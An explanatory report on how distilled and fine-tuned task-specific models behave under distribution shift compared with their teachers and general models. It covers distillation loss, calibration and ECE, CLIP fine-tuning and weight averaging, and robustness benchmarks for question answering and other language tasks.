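# How distilled and task-specific models behave outside their training distribution, compared with their teachers

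## Distillation, distribution shift and calibration: the background

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method that trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it is cheaper and faster to run. Developers use distillation when a large model does a job well but costs too much. For instance, a company that sorts customer messages by topic can have a large language model label a few hundred thousand of them, then train a small classifier on the labeled messages. That classifier is also a specialist, a model trained for one task. A general model is trained broadly and can follow instructions to do many tasks without being trained on each.

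Do distilled models, and task-specific models generally, do worse than general models on inputs unlike their training data? Does their narrowness at least make them easier to test, or does it only move the failures elsewhere?

### Soft labels and the distillation loss

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training uses hard labels. If a person has marked a photo "BMW", training pushes the probability of that class towards one and the rest towards zero. Distillation trains the student on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for all the classes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. They pointed out that a good classifier gives a photo of a BMW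 only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that this is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. Soft labels include this information about the wrong classes, which hard labels leave out.

The standard loss (the number that training tries to make small) combines both kinds of label. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, give it in this form:

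L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_S) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here y is the correct class, p_S is the student's list of probabilities for the input and p_T is the teacher's. CE is the cross-entropy, −ln p_S(y), which is zero when the student puts all its probability on the correct class and grows as the probability of that class shrinks. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_T(k) · ln(p_T(k) / p_S(k)), summed over all classes k. It is zero only when the two lists are identical. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. There is no distillation when λ is 0, and when λ is 1 the student is trained only to match the teacher, including its mistakes.

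Two imaginary students show what the second term adds:

| | Human label | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Cross-entropy | | | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| KL from teacher | | | 0.234 | 0.321 |
| Loss at λ = 0.5 | | | 0.372 | 0.416 |

The students tie when scored on the human label alone. Student B has the higher distillation loss because it ranks carrot above garbage truck, whereas the teacher ranks garbage truck higher.

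A very confident teacher produces soft labels that are almost hard. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, teacher probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards.

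Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still got only 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong. Those errors were largely due to its bias towards the class being too low, and after they raised the bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s. This is about the best case for distillation beyond the student's own data, but the teacher had trained on plenty of 3s, the test digits came from the same source as the training digits, and the researchers chose the correction that worked best on the test set itself.

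For language models, the same loss applies at each token position, with the possible next tokens in place of the classes. People also use "distillation" more loosely to mean training a student on text that a teacher generated.

### Four kinds of shift

Data are in distribution when they come from the same source as the data on which the model trained for its task, and out of distribution otherwise. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines test data as in distribution if P(x, y), the probability of an input x occurring with a label y, is the same as in training. Kannangara and Dutta use a stricter definition, under which out-of-distribution data must come from a source that was not used at any stage of the model's training. The two definitions agree for a small classifier trained from scratch, but not for a general model trained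 on much of the public web, since hardly anyone can say what its training data left out. A test that is out of distribution for a student may resemble data on which its teacher trained.

The simplest distribution shift is a change of domain, where the task and labels stay the same but the inputs come from a different source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets from real applications, including one in which a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the textbook example of a model trained on photos of dogs and then shown drawings of dogs. For text, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) pairs film reviews from IMDb with customer reviews.

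Corrupted inputs come from the same source as the training data but are damaged, such as blurred or noisy photos or text full of typing errors. ImageNet-C, which adds noise and similar damage to photos from the large ImageNet collection, is a common test of how models handle such inputs.

In a broken correlation, a feature that went along with the label in training, called a shortcut, stops doing so. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of distillation under shift, used a two-class version of MNIST with coloured digits. Colour agrees with the class for 80 to 90% of the training images and for 10% of the test images. The teacher, a 50-layer image network, got 11.9% of the test images right, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A model that used only colour would score 10%, so it is fairly clear that the teacher had learned to rely mostly on colour.

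Finally, a request can fall outside the label set. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has no right answer for a fox, but the softmax still produces two probabilities that add up to one. Customer services often receive such requests. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected queries for 150 intents, or things a user might want done, and added queries that fit none of them. Classifiers that sorted the in-scope queries well were poor at recognising the out-of-scope ones.

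Researchers have not settled on names for the types of distribution shift. A new domain or a corruption usually counts as covariate shift, where P(x) changes but P(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* treats unseen classes as a kind of feature shift, while Tamang and colleagues put them in a separate category, semantic shift. More importantly, robustness to one shift need not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues point to models that withstand corrupted images but still fail when the dataset changes, and to a method that improves robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harms it on satellite images.

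Not every distribution shift hurts performance. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in their benchmark only if the shift caused a substantial drop in accuracy, and they left out several realistic shifts that did not, such as classifying Yelp reviews across different users and years. A benchmark chosen this way is useful for developing remedies but is a poor guide to how often a change in data source hurts performance.

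### Calibration, ECE and temperature scaling

Besides accuracy under shift, operators want to know when a model is likely to be wrong, so they can send doubtful cases to a person or a larger model. A model is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence.

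Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of examples. Researchers instead sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is the number of predictions in that bin, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the fraction of a bin's predictions that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower one. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, which many papers would report as 5%.

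A model with a low ECE can still have uninformative confidence scores. The same model could assign 0.7 to all 200 answers, of which 140 are right, and have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help identify the 60 wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which again divides the logits by T. After training, the developer takes a fresh set of labelled examples, finds the T that gives their correct labels the highest average log-probability, and uses it for all later predictions. If the model was overconfident, this T is above 1 and lowers its confidence. The scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear correction of the logits has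 this property. By adjusting only T, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

T closes the gap between confidence and accuracy on the distribution that supplied the labelled examples, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data share one distribution. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) test what happens when the distributions differ. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on SWAG, a multiple-choice task of picking the most plausible continuation of a sentence. They then tested it on HellaSWAG, a harder version that exploits the statistical biases of such models. Accuracy fell from 79% on SWAG to 34% on HellaSWAG, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The best temperature was 0.99 for SWAG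 and 3.61 for HellaSWAG. Applying the temperature fitted on SWAG barely changed the ECE on HellaSWAG, which went from 12.6% to 12.8%.

Finding the temperature of 3.61 requires labelled examples from HellaSWAG, but a service whose inputs have just changed seldom has labels for the new ones. A few labelled examples may not be enough. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model gets every calibration example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every prediction.

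In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) compares a large teacher with its small student and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer the teacher's calibration. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro also distinguish calibration on the next token from calibration on whether the answer to a question is right. Users mostly care about whether the answer is right.

### Three differences that comparisons mix up

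Suppose a small distilled classifier fails on new inputs that a large general model handles well. The classifier's size, its training on a single task, or its use of a teacher's outputs rather than human labels could explain the failure. Comparing only these two models cannot show which.

Zhang and colleagues did better by adding a third model, a small network with the same architecture as the student but trained without a teacher. All three models do the same task, so differences in task breadth can't explain differences in their behaviour. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four styles, and ColorMNIST is the set of coloured digits.

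| Accuracy under shift (%) | PACS | OfficeHome | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-50) | 82.6 | 70.7 | 11.9 |
| Small network, labels only (ResNet-18) | 76.0 | 63.5 | 11.0 |
| Small network, distilled (ResNet-18) | 81.1 | 65.4 | 12.9 |

On PACS, the smaller network scores 6.6 points lower, and training it on the teacher's outputs recovers 5.1 of those points. Distillation therefore reduces a weakness caused by the network's size, but someone who compared only teacher and student would have blamed distillation for the remaining gap. On OfficeHome, it recovers just 2.0 of 7.3 points. On ColorMNIST, it makes almost no difference, as expected when the teacher itself relies on colour. The gain on PACS also depends on the student. Distillation added 0.8 points with the somewhat larger ResNet-34 but lowered the score of one very small network by 0.7.

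Earlier training matters more than any of this. The distilled student in the table started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and without them its accuracy on PACS was 38.2%. So a task-specific model can still owe most of its robustness to earlier, broader training.

In calibration studies, the effect of model size is easily confused with the effects of other differences between models. Within one family of image networks, Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew with depth and width, which suggests that small students may be better calibrated. Desai and Durrett found that BERT and its successor RoBERTa were more accurate, and in most settings better calibrated, than two older language models with a few million parameters or fewer. These findings don't conflict, because BERT and RoBERTa also had a different architecture and a great deal of pretraining, which makes the second comparison weak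 evidence about the effect of size.

In Kannangara and Dutta's experiments, the teachers of the smaller language models were also trained on the task. Teacher and student therefore differed in size but hardly in breadth, so the results cannot show whether a broad teacher would have done better than a narrow student outside the training distribution.

Much of the other evidence comes from even looser comparisons, between a fine-tuned specialist and a general model that was not its teacher and is often a very different size. These comparisons help in choosing between the two models, but they do not isolate the effect of distillation. This report therefore specifies which comparison each case below makes. It also matters whether a model is worse only on shifted data or worse everywhere. One way to tell is to measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's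 in-distribution accuracy predicts.

One could isolate the effect of narrowness by training a general model further on a single task without changing its size.

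## CLIP: what a general image model loses when it is trained for one task

Researchers have run this experiment on CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its own text, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photo, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is most similar to the photo's. This is called zero-shot use because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

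A developer who has labelled examples can instead fine-tune CLIP, which means continuing its training on those examples alone. The resulting specialist is as large as the original model and isn't distilled from a teacher, so if it does worse on shifted data, neither a reduction in size nor distillation can be the reason.

Most of these studies fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and then test it on five other collections with some or all of the same classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected with the same procedure as the original. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photos that a ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified.

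### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that a model is good at recognising objects in general. Effective robustness removes this part of the score. Researchers plot many ordinary models, with ImageNet accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a line through them. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, write it as

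ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet, acc_out is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The line is straight only after a rescaling of both accuracies, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). For ImageNet-V2 their fit is

logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896

Take a model that gets 68.3% on ImageNet. Its rescaled accuracy is ln(0.683 / 0.317) = 0.768. The line gives 0.9225 × 0.768 − 0.4896 = 0.219, which converts back to 55.4%. One of the CLIP models has exactly this ImageNet accuracy when used zero-shot, and it gets 61.9% on ImageNet-V2. Its effective robustness is therefore 6.5 points. (ImageNet is only a reference point here, because zero-shot CLIP did not train on it.)

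Andreassen and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 204 ImageNet models, of which only a handful were above the line and so had any effective robustness. Effective robustness doesn't measure whether a model is good enough to use, since a poor model can be well above the line. A model can also lose effective robustness while its accuracy on shifted data rises, if its ImageNet accuracy rises faster.

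### What fine-tuning costs

Zero-shot CLIP was the first clear exception to the trend. Radford and colleagues found that its gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift was up to 75% smaller than that of standard ImageNet models. They expected some advantage, because a model not trained on ImageNet cannot learn correlations that hold only there.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, also tests a linear classifier trained with ImageNet labels on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which the paper equates with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy over seven test sets with shifted distributions fell slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 4.7 points and on ObjectNet by 3.8, while the drops on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A were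 smaller, at 2.8 and 1.9 points. Accuracy hardly changed on two sets of video frames and clearly improved only on ImageNet-V2.

Fine-tuning usually changes the encoder as well, and this costs more. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, give these figures for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model:

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
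|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 80.7 | +12.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.4 | +8.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 64.0 | −13.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 | −3.2 |
| ObjectNet | 54.0 | 49.1 | −4.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 35.2 | −14.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.4 | 52.8 | −5.6 |

The average combines a gain on ImageNet-V2 with an average drop of about 9 points on the other four sets. ImageNet-V2 is so similar to ImageNet that most of the ImageNet gain carries over. Anyone who tested the fine-tuned model only on new images collected the same way as ImageNet's would conclude that it had become better at handling new data.

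Even on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy rises, the fine-tuned model does only about as well as an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The line predicts 69.6% for a model with 80.7% on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned model gets 70.4%. Its effective robustness falls from 6.5 points to 0.8, assuming Kim and colleagues used the same version of ImageNet-V2 as the study that fitted the line.

How much accuracy CLIP loses under shift depends on training details whose effects ordinary testing on ImageNet does not reveal. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, worked mainly with the largest CLIP model. Training only a linear classifier lowered its average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.4% to 72.6%, while fine-tuning the whole image encoder lowered it to 68.6%. They also trained ViT-B/16 models with different learning rates, which set how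 far each training step moves the weights. Two of these models were within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under shift.

The general model is not always the better choice under shift. Wortsman and colleagues also tested zero-shot CLIP on satellite images and wildlife photos from the WILDS benchmark, and it scored below 30% on both. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP also does badly at some fine distinctions, such as those between models of car, species of flower and variants of aircraft. They add that its performance can be close to guessing on tasks unlikely to appear in its training data, such as judging the distance to the nearest car.

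### How the advantage disappears, and how to get it back

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They worked mostly with BiT, a family of image classifiers that other researchers had pretrained on up to 300 million images. The pretrained models showed effective robustness early in fine-tuning, but it peaked and then declined. By the time training converged, it was gone on ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights had almost none at any point.

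Captions are not needed for the effect, since BiT, which does not use text, shows it too. Andreassen and colleagues tested a BiT model zero-shot by matching its original classes to ImageNet's. It had as much effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. Larger models and larger, more varied pretraining datasets raised the peak effective robustness.

The amount of task-specific data matters too. Radford and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features with 1 to 128 examples per class, and effective robustness fell as the number grew. With 16 examples per class, the classifier matched the ImageNet accuracy of zero-shot CLIP, which uses no labeled examples, but was less robust.

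The cause is less clear. Radford and colleagues suggested that the fine-tuned model may exploit correlations peculiar to ImageNet, but said they had no confident answer. The model may also simply forget what it learned earlier. Andreassen and colleagues tested this on a small network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell only to 63%, but effective robustness on a newer version of CIFAR-10 was no better, so remembering the old task was not enough to keep the model robust on the new one, at least in this small case.

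They found no way to keep high effective robustness at high accuracy. The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues proposed, called WiSE-FT, is surprisingly simple. They fine-tune CLIP as usual and then average each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight of the original:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions in which the two models' weights are mixed. The recommended value is 0.5 when nothing is known about the target data. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually produces one that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot model's weights and did not move them too far.

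Kim and colleagues report that the averaged ViT-B/16 model scores 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on average under shift. It beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. For the largest CLIP model, the average under shift was 76.9% with the averaged model, compared with 73.4% zero-shot and 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues' own method, which trains small added modules, does slightly better with ViT-B/16, reaching 82.0% on ImageNet and 64.8% under shift.

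Accuracy recovered more fully than effective robustness. The averaged ViT-B/16 gets 72.8% on ImageNet-V2, which is 1.9 points above the 70.9% that the line predicts. The fine-tuned model was 0.8 points above the line, and the original model was 6.5 points above it.

Part of the explanation may be that the two models are confident on different images. In experiments where only the linear classifier differed, Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under shift. When the two disagree, the average tends to match the prediction of the model better suited to the image.

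The averaged model has the same size and the same 1,000 classes as the fine-tuned one, so a model can do a single task without losing accuracy under distribution shift. The loss comes from the usual way of training it for that task. But averaging requires a general model of the same architecture. A developer who trains a small student from scratch has no such model, and must hope that the student learns robustness from the teacher's outputs.

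### Small students of CLIP

*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of a teacher's out-of-distribution robustness passes to its students. The teacher was a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and the students were trained only on ImageNet. Plain distillation trains the student to match the teacher on the ImageNet photos. The paper's method also uses altered copies of those photos. For each photo, it finds a small change that makes the teacher as wrong as possible, then passes the result through an image generator, which makes the change more like a natural variation. It keeps the new image only if the teacher still classifies it correctly. The student then learns to match the teacher on both the original and the altered photos.

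| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP teacher (ViT-L/14) | 79.9 | 72.9 | 87.7 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| ViT-B/16, no teacher | 79.9 | 67.9 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| ViT-B/16, plain distillation | 78.6 | 67.2 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 16.0 |
| ViT-B/16, distillation with altered photos | 79.6 | 69.9 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |

All four models are within 1.3 points of one another on ImageNet, so the differences in the other columns almost entirely reflect effective robustness. On renditions, plain distillation closes about a quarter of the gap between a network that had no teacher and the teacher, and distillation with the altered photos closes about half. The pattern is similar for sketches. On ImageNet-A, plain distillation makes the student slightly worse than the network that had no teacher, and distillation with the altered photos closes only 28% of the gap.

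Part of the improvement comes from the altered photos themselves. When Zhou and colleagues used them as ordinary extra training data, without distillation, accuracy on renditions rose from 39.5% to 51.7%. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs on these photos raised it further, to 65.1%.

A much smaller student gained less robustness. Distillation raised the accuracy of ResNet-34, which has about a fourteenth of the teacher's parameters, from 32.4% to 46.0% on renditions. This closed a quarter of the gap to the teacher, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.9 points. A teacher trained only on ImageNet raised the same student's ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points, but raised its accuracy on renditions to only 38.7%. A developer who chose between the teachers by the student's ImageNet accuracy would have picked the one that gave less robustness to drawings.

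Students also inherit CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP is less robust to artificial damage such as blur and noise than to changes of style. On ImageNet-C, where a lower error score is better, the teacher scored 60.2 and the ViT-B/16 trained without a teacher scored 54.5. Plain distillation raised the student's error to 61.5. Distillation with the altered photos lowered it to 53.2, about the same as training without a teacher.

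The ShiftKD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues did not use CLIP as a teacher, so it gives an idea of what an ordinary teacher can pass on. Its main teacher was pretrained on ImageNet. As on PACS, distillation closed most of the gap between student and teacher on DomainNet, a larger collection with 345 classes in six styles. The teacher scored 38.8%, while the student scored 34.4% on its own and 37.5% with distillation. On the coloured digits, even training the teacher with a method designed to discourage shortcuts raised the student's score only from 10.3% to 11.4%.

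Zhang and colleagues also compared plain distillation with 15 more elaborate methods, and none had a higher average over the five datasets. A stronger teacher did not help either. The student scored 81.1% on PACS with the original teacher, but 78.8% with a larger one that itself scored 83.3%. A more robust teacher did help in the CLIP experiments, probably because CLIP was trained on a much broader dataset, and not just because it was a few points more accurate.

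More recent work distils CLIP into compact models that remain general, with their own image and text encoders. In *Recursive CLIP*, Mazurek, Presta and Byra (2026) trained a student on about 14 million captioned images. It came within 4 points of its teacher on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. This is far better than the narrow students of Zhou and colleagues did on renditions, but the test is much easier because this student is as large as its teacher and was trained on many kinds of web images.

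The losses were larger on some other tasks, and testing only on shifted versions of ImageNet would not have revealed them. The student's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 66.1% on flower species and from 88.3% to 81.1% on food dishes, though it matched the teacher on pet breeds.

Mazurek and colleagues then reduced the number of stored parameters by reusing the same layers. The full-sized student, with 150 million parameters, got 72.5% on ImageNet, a version with 107 million got 68.8%, and the smallest, with 37 million, got 52.0%. Without a teacher, the 107-million version got only 36.5%. The choice of distillation method makes a smaller difference. *CLIP-RD* (2026) describes a way to match more of the relations between the teacher's image and text representations, which gains 1.1 to 2.0 points over an earlier method on shifted versions of ImageNet and lowers the error on corrupted images.

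### Were the drawings ever out of distribution?

CLIP's training data came from the internet, which is full of drawings, paintings and cartoons. A sketch of a dog is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photos, but probably not for CLIP. If so, CLIP's results on these sets show how much its training data covered, and are weak evidence of how it handles images unlike that data.

Radford and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. They wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and relies on a training set so varied that everything will be in distribution, which they called "a naive assumption". They also checked for copies of test images in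 the training data and found that these rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But that check only finds near-duplicates, so it would not count other sketches, however many the training data contained.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the other sketches as well (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as photos, renditions or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the remaining 200 million images, and kept only those sorted with high confidence. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds and tested them on the usual test sets, after removing images of the wrong kind from those too.

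| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photos (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, when its training data contains none. The proportion lost stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photos would make up for the missing renditions. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on its larger, private training set, but the result would probably not be very different.

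*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes CLIP models trained on several styles of image and tested on a style that was left out. Models trained on more styles did better on the missing one, but still worse than a model that had trained on similar images.

The objection is therefore right about renditions and sketches, but it does not apply to the photos. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP trained only on photos had as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as CLIP trained on the full mixture, so the advantage on unusual photos does not depend on training on drawings. It may still depend on training on unusual photos, which are also plentiful on the web. Their experiment was not designed to rule that out.

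Fine-tuning lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 14.9 points on ImageNet-A, which contains only photos, and by 13.6 points on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R, it made CLIP worse at a kind of image that its original training had covered. A developer should therefore expect the largest losses where the general model's training was broad and the new training data are narrow. On inputs that the general model's training didn't cover either, such as the MNIST digits, there may be little advantage to lose.

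The objection also applies less to the narrow students. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet and altered versions of its photos, which included very few renditions. Drawings were therefore close to a new kind of input for these students, but the students still got up to half of the teacher's advantage on them.

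## Question answering and other language tasks: prompted general models against fine-tuned specialists

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is roughly the language counterpart of the CLIP studies on images. It compares more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 question-answering datasets. A model receives a passage and a question about it and must answer, usually in a few words. The training data came from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages. The other 15 datasets served as shifted test sets, with passages from sources such as the New York Times, Reddit, Amazon reviews and medical articles. Answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit for sharing some words with the correct answer. People score about 95 on SQuAD.

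Many of the models are specialists fine-tuned on SQuAD. Others are general models used either zero-shot or with in-context learning, where the prompt includes one or four solved SQuAD examples and the model's weights don't change. Effective robustness is again a model's height above a line, but here the line is fitted to the fully fine-tuned models, so their average effective robustness is zero.

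### What affected robustness in question answering

Among the fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely predicted the average score on the other datasets. Encoders such as BERT and text generators such as GPT-2 followed the same trend, and larger versions of them had no clear advantage in effective robustness. Almost all models lost accuracy under shift, except on a test set of new questions about Wikipedia articles, where scores hardly changed. As with ImageNet-V2, results on new data from the same source gave little indication of the losses on other datasets.

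The general models used zero-shot or with in-context learning were well above the line. The best specialist beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the shifted datasets. More training on the task reduced the general models' robustness advantage, as it did for CLIP. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, the SQuAD score rose and effective robustness fell. Models that learned from a few examples to write out the answer, much as they had written text in pretraining, were more robust than models that used the standard method of adding a new layer to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage.

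Two kinds of remedy made no noticeable difference, leaving models close to the trend of ordinary fine-tuned models. The first, parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and adapters, trains only a small share of the weights, which earlier work had suggested might preserve robustness. The second, which includes RXF and FreeLB, trains the model to withstand small disturbances. Yuan, Chen and colleagues later tried five remedies on a wider range of tasks in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023). FreeLB was the best of them, but it raised the score on news articles only from 63.8 to 65.0 and lowered some other scores. Neither group tested averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which had worked well for CLIP.

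These results come from one training set, so it is unclear how far they apply to specialists trained on something other than Wikipedia. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues also cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have lowered the general models' accuracy on long passages.

### Losing fewer points and scoring higher

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference), finding names in text, and question answering. Each task has one dataset for training and three shifted ones for testing. The specialists are small fine-tuned models, and the general models include OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was among the strongest at the time.

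On their training distributions, the specialists beat zero-shot text-davinci-003 on all five tasks, by 8 to 41 points. On the 15 shifted datasets, the general model scored higher on nine and the specialists on six, including all three that test finding names. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised most of the general model's scores, but it still led on nine of the shifted datasets.

These figures show both relative robustness, measured by how many points a model loses under shift, and absolute robustness, measured by its score on the shifted data. The table shows five of the fifteen shifts.

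| Training data → shifted data | Specialist | Points lost | text-davinci-003, zero-shot | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: MNLI → WANLI | 89.4 → 63.3 | 26 | 69.7 → 52.2 | 18 |
| Names: FewNERD → WNUT | 79.9 → 45.5 | 34 | 39.0 → 32.5 | 6 |
| Questions: SQuAD → NewsQA | 93.1 → 63.8 | 29 | 83.7 → 54.8 | 29 |
| Questions: SQuAD → SearchQA | 93.1 → 37.5 | 56 | 83.7 → 63.7 | 20 |
| Sentiment: Amazon → DynaSent | 90.9 → 47.4 | 44 | 82.9 → 70.1 | 13 |

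The general model loses fewer points than the specialist in every row, though only slightly fewer on NewsQA. But in the first three rows the specialist still scores higher on the shifted data. This is clearest on the names task, where the specialist loses 34 points and the general model loses 6, but the specialist is still 13 points ahead because the general model was already poor at the task. Someone choosing a model for shifted data should compare the models' scores on that data rather than their drops.

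A useless model can also show a small drop in accuracy, or even a gain. T0-3B, a smaller general model, was right on 10.6% of the comments in the standard toxicity dataset and 80.9% of those in a version altered to fool classifiers. Most likely, it labelled nearly every comment toxic, and most comments are harmless in the first set but toxic in the second. LLaMA-7B, given solved examples, showed nearly the reverse, with 89.7% and 20.2%.

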